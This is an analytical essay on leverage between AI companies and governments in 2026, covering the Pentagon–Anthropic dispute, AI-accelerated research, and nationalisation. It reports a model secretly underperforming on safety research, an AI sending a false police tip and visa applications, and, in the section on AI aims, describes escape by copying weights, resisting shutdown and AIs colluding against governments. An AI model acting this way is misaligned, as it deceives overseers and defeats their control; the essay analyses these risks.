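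Money can improve a company's position too. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private US investment in AI in 2024. The figures don't cover quite the same things, but a 33-fold difference suggests it would be hard for the government to build its own alternative. A government that relies on this investment for growth and tax revenue also has more to lose if a company leaves. If the company could move abroad, its outside option might rise from 10 to 30, which would raise its share in the second case from 45 to 55.

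Political influence changes what officials try to get rather than what the state would lose. A minister who hopes for campaign donations might accept 40 units for the state when 55 were available. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby harder against restraints as they grow richer, and perhaps to use their own models to sway public opinion. Barnett thinks this influence could be reversed, but that society's dependence on AI would be hard to reverse.

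### From a lead of months to a large gap

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years. Cotra argues that one company could get far ahead even if its lead in time doesn't grow, because if AI makes AI research much faster, each month of that lead will contain more progress.

Suppose a rival stays three months behind the leading AI developer. At the old pace of research, the leader is ahead by three months of progress. If research becomes ten times as fast, the same lag amounts to 30 months of progress at the old pace, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Rivals' models and ordinary institutions might then all be inadequate defences against the leader's AI.

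The police and the army would have to rely on a single AI company. If that company had trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would depend on systems that could secretly act against it. The company could also refuse to sell its best model and instead use it to develop weapons that threatened the army. Cotra calls this plausible if progress is fast enough.

The argument assumes that the rival stays three months behind. It might catch up faster by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or using its own AI to rediscover them. Nobody knows how much the delay would shrink, but if it fell to one month while progress ran at ten times the old pace, the gap would equal ten months of progress at the old pace instead of 30.

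A lead in AI also matters less where its results take a long time to put to use, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed. If a new material takes 24 months to get into production, discovering it a few months early is worth little. The lead would matter more if robots made manufacturing much faster, or if the leader could patent every discovery first. Cyberattacks don't depend on manufacturing, so a company's lead in cyber skills could matter immediately.

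### How much faster AI research has become

The best evidence on Cotra's premise is METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny, they estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

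Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. On the simplest reading, research that now goes at twice the old pace would go at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the cause of the acceleration.

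The speed-up is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Even close observers had expected a smaller speed-up; Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

OpenAI's agents are also doing more of the company's research. In October they completed an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This measures how much work the agents can do without help, not how much faster the research goes.

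Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so AI has to speed up the researchers by more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Estimates of how much more differ widely. In July, Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, used a formula based on Greenblatt's:

research speed-up = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the multiplier on how much work the researchers get done, and C is the multiplier on their computing power. If their computing power stays the same, C is 1 and L has to be about 3.5 to double the pace.

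Kwa estimated L from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an L of the square root of 8, or 2.8. Kwa thought 2.5 was a reasonable central estimate, partly because AI may write code that is longer than necessary or barely useful. An L of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast, not far below what METR found in the autumn.

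Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a much higher figure for L, about 10, in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
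3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the pace.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits her estimate. But self-reports can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

The overall pace of progress affects a developer's leverage more than the value of L does. If the pace doubles, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. That would make a rival's model a somewhat worse substitute, but far from useless.

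Cotra worries that the speed-up will compound as better models make research faster still. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but METR's interviewees described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

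The evidence therefore supports Cotra's claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that one company is pulling away from the others. OpenAI's agents are improving quickly too. If all the leading labs speed up together, a government would still have several suppliers, at least for work that doesn't require the best model.

A government may get little warning if this changes. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and she thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

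### Countries without a frontier lab

Most governments have no leading AI developer on their territory, so they have to bargain with both a foreign company and the state that hosts it. The company usually wants more customers, while its government may want to keep the technology from rivals or use it to win concessions.

The host state's leverage doesn't depend on AGI. In June 2026, after the US ordered that foreign access be licensed, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that users in allied countries lost access without warning. They cite an estimate that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. Companies could also use access as a threat. Segal warns that they could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

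A group of rich democracies could build their own model, which Leicht estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The group could afford this but would need around three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at least at the start, American coding agents. The US could withhold both, or retaliate by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

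These countries could instead make the US need them more. An essay from the research organisation Forethought suggests that they host data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI, invest in AI companies, and be willing to send their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the US shuts them out.

These measures could help an ally bargain with the US. Under Nash's rule, each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of the remaining value. Suppose a deal is worth 100 units, and without it the US would have 40 and the ally 10. The ally gets 35. If the ally can withhold equipment that the US needs, the US might have only 10 without a deal, and the ally would get 50. If China also offered the ally access worth 40, the ally would get 65.

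The ally's threat to switch to China must be credible, but switching would put its alliance with the US at risk, and Forethought concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. The ally's position could also weaken with time. If the US used superintelligence to build its own factories, it might no longer need its allies' equipment, so Forethought advises these countries to secure guarantees early. Its most extreme proposal is a set of "kill switches" that would let them destroy US data centres if the US broke the deal.

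### AI systems with aims of their own

An AI system could hold leverage itself only if it had lasting aims and could pursue them without its operator's cooperation. An ordinary model has almost no alternative to cooperating, because the company can retrain it or switch it off. Barnett describes how a future system might escape this control by obtaining its own computing power, copying its weights to new servers and adapting when people tried to shut it down. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so people could hardly be sure they had deleted every copy.

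Cotra also suggests that the AI systems that run the American and Chinese armies will probably go through similar training, which could give both of them reasons to undermine human control. They might then cooperate against both governments, even if they had different aims.

There is little sign of anything like this yet. GPT-6 Astra secretly did worse work on some safety research, which shows that a model can withhold effort, but not that it would bargain for something in return.

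An AI that bargained for itself would probably need most of what people mean by AGI, including long-term memory, sound judgement and the ability to act reliably without supervision. Current systems have each of these only in part. An AI might need much less capability to copy itself, and Barnett notes that some systems could spread widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale harm.

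A company could gain leverage over its government just by being well ahead in one thing the state can't do without, such as defending its networks. To overpower the state, as in Cotra's scenario, the company would need AI far better than people at research, planning and weapons development, and some way to produce the weapons.

### Limits on a company's leverage

Competition is the simplest limit on developers' leverage over governments. Forethought adds that the maker of a general-purpose technology often captures only a small part of the value it creates, because customers also need factories, skilled staff and trusted brands to use it.

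Competition between AI companies does more to keep prices down than to protect a government from demands that all the companies share. If every leading company opposes the same safety law, a government can't escape the pressure by switching suppliers. It is also hard to keep several companies about equally capable, and Cotra warns that a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

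Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a government a substitute that no supplier can take back. They are less useful for tasks that need the most capable AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe official tests in July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a test with 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. A government could run much of its administration on such a model, but relying on it to defend networks against a more capable model would be risky.

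Developers also depend on things that states can cut off. Barnett points out that a few factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. A data centre with that many chips is hard to hide and needs a great deal of electricity. But a finished model can run on a handful of chips, so control over chips gives states the most leverage before training ends. Companies also rely on courts to enforce their contracts and protect their property, and they could lose that protection if they openly defied the state.

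A state can ultimately use force. A reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a government. Segal writes that there is little question that the Communist Party commands the technology companies in China.

How much a state would gain by seizing a lab depends on how much of the research AI does. Today the lab's researchers could resign, and the captured models would soon be out of date, especially if progress elsewhere was fast. If AI did most of the research, a state that took the computers would get most of the lab's capacity to do research. The automation that gives a company its lead could therefore also make the company more valuable to seize. In the example, the seized assets might then be worth 90 units instead of 60, and the company's share would fall from 20 to 5.

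That reasoning fails if the AI is loyal to the company and, after a seizure, works badly or works against its new owner. Cotra favours two rules. The first would address this problem by requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that. The second would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that none could keep its best AI to itself.

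Both rules would need outside inspectors, and neither would give the government a second supplier. The first might also limit a government that had nationalised a lab, as long as officials couldn't retrain the model to obey them.

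## What governments and AI companies have been able to force on each other

The US government and the leading AI companies tested their power over each other several times in 2026. The longest dispute was between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military may use an AI model.

### Anthropic's refusal

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

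Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the following events from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept that language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. The US government has used the act, which dates from the Korean War, to expand aluminium and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID pandemic. It isn't clear how the act would have applied to a software company's terms of service.

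The government instead designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets it exclude a company from defence contracts over vulnerabilities such as spying or sabotage. Between 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days.

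Segal points out that Claude was supporting US operations in Iran at the time. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon contradicted itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The six months are a rough measure of how much the Pentagon depended on Claude, which it could do without eventually but not immediately.

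Anthropic could also manage without the Pentagon, though it gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In October it was still preparing a share sale that *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls "blockbuster", so the dispute evidently hadn't scared investors away.

Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observes that the Pentagon could simply have wound down its relationship with Anthropic. Segal thinks it apparently went further to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. Suppose an AI company gets 2% of its revenue from the military and another 15% from defence contractors. Refusing a demand costs it 2% if it loses only the military contract, but 17% if it loses the contractors as well, and many managers who would accept the smaller loss will give in to avoid the larger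 one. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations, presumably because they could see the same thing happening to them.

### Two laws and two courts

The government had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Rules for Anthropic at an early stage |
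| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Sets aside the designation before it |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Upholds the other designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim".

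Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. A commander does need to know that a system will stay available throughout an operation. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it hardly justifies banning a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

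The appeals court had signalled its view in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

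At the hearing in May, one of the two judges in the majority had called Claude "a fundamental black box", and the other worried that it might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both worries apply to every frontier model. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough to justify excluding a supplier, the Secretary could exclude almost any AI company he has a dispute with.

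On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, similarly arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

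The ruling still stands, and it affects government contractors as well as the Pentagon. Lawyers at Blank Rome list dropping Anthropic's products entirely among the steps contractors should consider (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has given way. The Pentagon never got Claude without restrictions, and Anthropic kept its two bans but lost a customer. The Pentagon did make it more damaging for a company to refuse its demands. That may matter more in its dealings with other companies than it did with Anthropic.

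### Weaknesses in encryption

A dispute over cryptography became public in December. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

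The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had reported them to the government and had consulted closely with officials on what to disclose (Anthropic, 2026). The statement doesn't announce a pause. Both companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

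The two companies also endorse cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They seem to be responding to someone who had asked them to slow down.

If officials did want a pause, they seem to have got something less. The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and tightened security around their best models. They had their own reasons to do this, since a published attack would endanger them and their customers. Both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. The NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which pleased them. Because the government and the companies had such similar interests, the episode is weak evidence of who would win a real conflict.

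Officials learned of the weaknesses because the labs told them. If a lab had kept quiet, the government might not have known what to ask for.

VandeHei also reports, without naming sources, that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, in something like a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the government already has more control over the labs than its public actions suggest.

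### A voluntary promise and two sets of demands

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

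Trump wanted to calm voters' fears without slowing an industry that was lifting the stock market. Without the accord, the companies could have carried on, and Trump could have asked Congress for a law. Neither side had to give up much, because the accord has no penalties.

Ten days later the White House sounded much firmer. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, none of which officials processed. The company also disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair any harm.

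The task force specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The rule therefore depends on companies reporting their own incidents, as Anthropic had just done. A less forthcoming company might conclude from the reaction to Anthropic's disclosure that it is safer not to report.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has stronger powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic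 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

A company can walk away from a contract, but it has to comply with a subpoena or challenge it in court. Still, the FTC is relying on a law against unfair and deceptive practices. The agency can use it to punish a company that misleads customers about its safeguards, but the law wasn't written for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train.

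### Companies that ask for limits

The labs have also asked the government to restrain them. Amodei published a call for oversight on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recounts that Amodei went further on 30 November. He called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, under which labs would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

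A company can sincerely want a law against something it is doing. Suppose two labs each earn 10 if both race, and 12 if both slow down, because accidents become rarer. If only one slows down, it earns 4 and the other earns 15. Each lab earns more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and earn 10, although both would prefer 12. A promise to slow down that is only morally binding doesn't change these earnings, because breaking it carries no fine. With a fine of 7 for racing, each lab would earn more by slowing down whatever its rival does. Against a slow rival, it would earn 12 by slowing down and 8 by racing. Against a racing rival, it would earn 4 by slowing down and 3 by racing.

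By early December Congress had passed no such law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A $20 million audit would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $30 million. Lawmakers could partly answer this objection by exempting small developers, though safety advocates point out that small models carry risks too.

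Another obstacle is distrust. According to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. The companies also disagree with each other. In July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei agreed on independent testing but not on how large a part Washington should play (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

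This failure is evidence against the idea that AI companies can already get what they want from governments, but only if they really want these laws. One way to tell is to look at what they do against their own commercial interests. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks and postponed its releases, which puts it at a disadvantage in a close race. But all the labs are still building more capable models.

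Altman has also suggested giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI through a public investment fund. Money from the stake might go to ordinary Americans, and owning it would give the government a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow.

### What a state can do, and where it stops working

| Means | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | The state loses the product too |
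| Compulsion | The threat to use the Defense Production Act | Officials can demand an existing model more easily than a new one |
| Licensing | The June order on foreign access to Anthropic's models | Officials have to judge models that the company knows better |
| Export controls | Restrictions on chipmaking equipment | Smuggling, and other countries' own production |
| Nationalisation | None so far | The state may get the computers without the people |

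Licensing has worked fastest, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models after the June order. A company with its staff, offices and data centres in the country has little choice but to comply.

The more a government demands of an AI lab, the harder it is to compel. jhallard imagines the Pentagon dispute escalating in stages. First the state forces a lab to hand over a model without contractual restrictions, but within a few months that model is no longer among the best. The state then demands the newest model, which refuses some military requests because of how the lab trained it. Finally the state orders the lab to train a version that doesn't refuse. This order is harder to enforce than one for ventilators or masks, which officials can specify precisely, because nobody can specify exactly how a trained model should behave.

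In jhallard's story, the lab obeys the government. A few senior researchers then leave, the rest work more slowly, and investors and customers go elsewhere, so the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

Some of the mechanisms in this invented story are real. No lab has a complete written recipe for a frontier model, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few people. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to quit. Meta hired top researchers from rival labs for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up when jhallard was writing.

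jhallard may overestimate how many people would leave. In a war, or if the government took over every lab at once, many researchers might stay out of patriotism or because there was nowhere else to do the work.

Even with the staff in place, a government may be unable to verify that a system it has seized follows its orders. Testers can observe how a model behaves in the situations they try, but it may behave differently in others. The appeals judges' worry about a black box would apply equally to a state-owned model.

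### Whether the time for restraint is limited

Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later decide they must. The restraint he describes is an international agreement that bans training above a certain amount of computing power. States would gather their AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermined the limit, and let other states check that they complied.

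Better training methods would gradually make such a limit ineffective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can find any group of more than 100. The number of chips needed would have to fall a thousandfold before somebody could train the model undetected, which would take about 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast one.

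He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The first group includes progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he wants governments to start now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring labs to report their models' abilities.

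jhallard expects states to tighten their control instead. On this view, a government was never going to leave such an important technology entirely in private hands, and when the stakes are high enough it can rewrite the law. The events of 2026 give this some support. Within nine months the US government had blacklisted a leading lab, licensed foreign access to its models and demanded incident reports from the whole industry.

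Both could be right, because a government can control companies without controlling the technology. It could nationalise every lab on its territory and still be unable to stop a foreign lab, or a group with stolen weights and a few chips. Nationalisation might even make it less willing to restrain AI, since it would own the models and fear falling behind its rivals. Barnett's plan needs rival states to inspect each other's data centres. The US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites, but only after decades of fear.

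Barnett's argument is therefore stronger on whether states could stop dangerous AI from spreading, though his timing is much less certain, given the gap between 1.7 and 6.3 years. The case for tighter control is stronger on who will win disputes between a government and the labs on its territory.

### Whether leverage is moving to the companies

None of these episodes from 2026 shows the US government publicly giving up something it wanted because it couldn't do without a company's model. The Pentagon chose to lose Claude during a war rather than accept two restrictions. When officials used their legal powers, the company complied or went to court. The companies' main advantage was that they knew what their models could do before the government did.

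This evidence is thin, and all of it comes from one administration in one country. It may also be misleading, because the most one-sided bargains would probably never become public. Negotiations can stay secret, as the cryptography talks did for months, and a government that badly needed a model would accept the company's terms quietly.

Several things would show leverage moving to the companies:

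- The Pentagon drops the designation without a court order, or an agency keeps postponing a removal deadline, because no other model can do the work.
- Governments accept limits on use in new contracts that they had refused in old ones.
- A company raises its price to governments well above what private customers pay for the same service, and they keep buying.
- Officials abandon a tax, a law or an investigation after a company threatens to withhold its models.

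The first would be the most convincing, since the Pentagon has publicly committed to doing without Claude. Reversing that would be embarrassing, so the Pentagon would probably do it only if the alternatives had become much worse.
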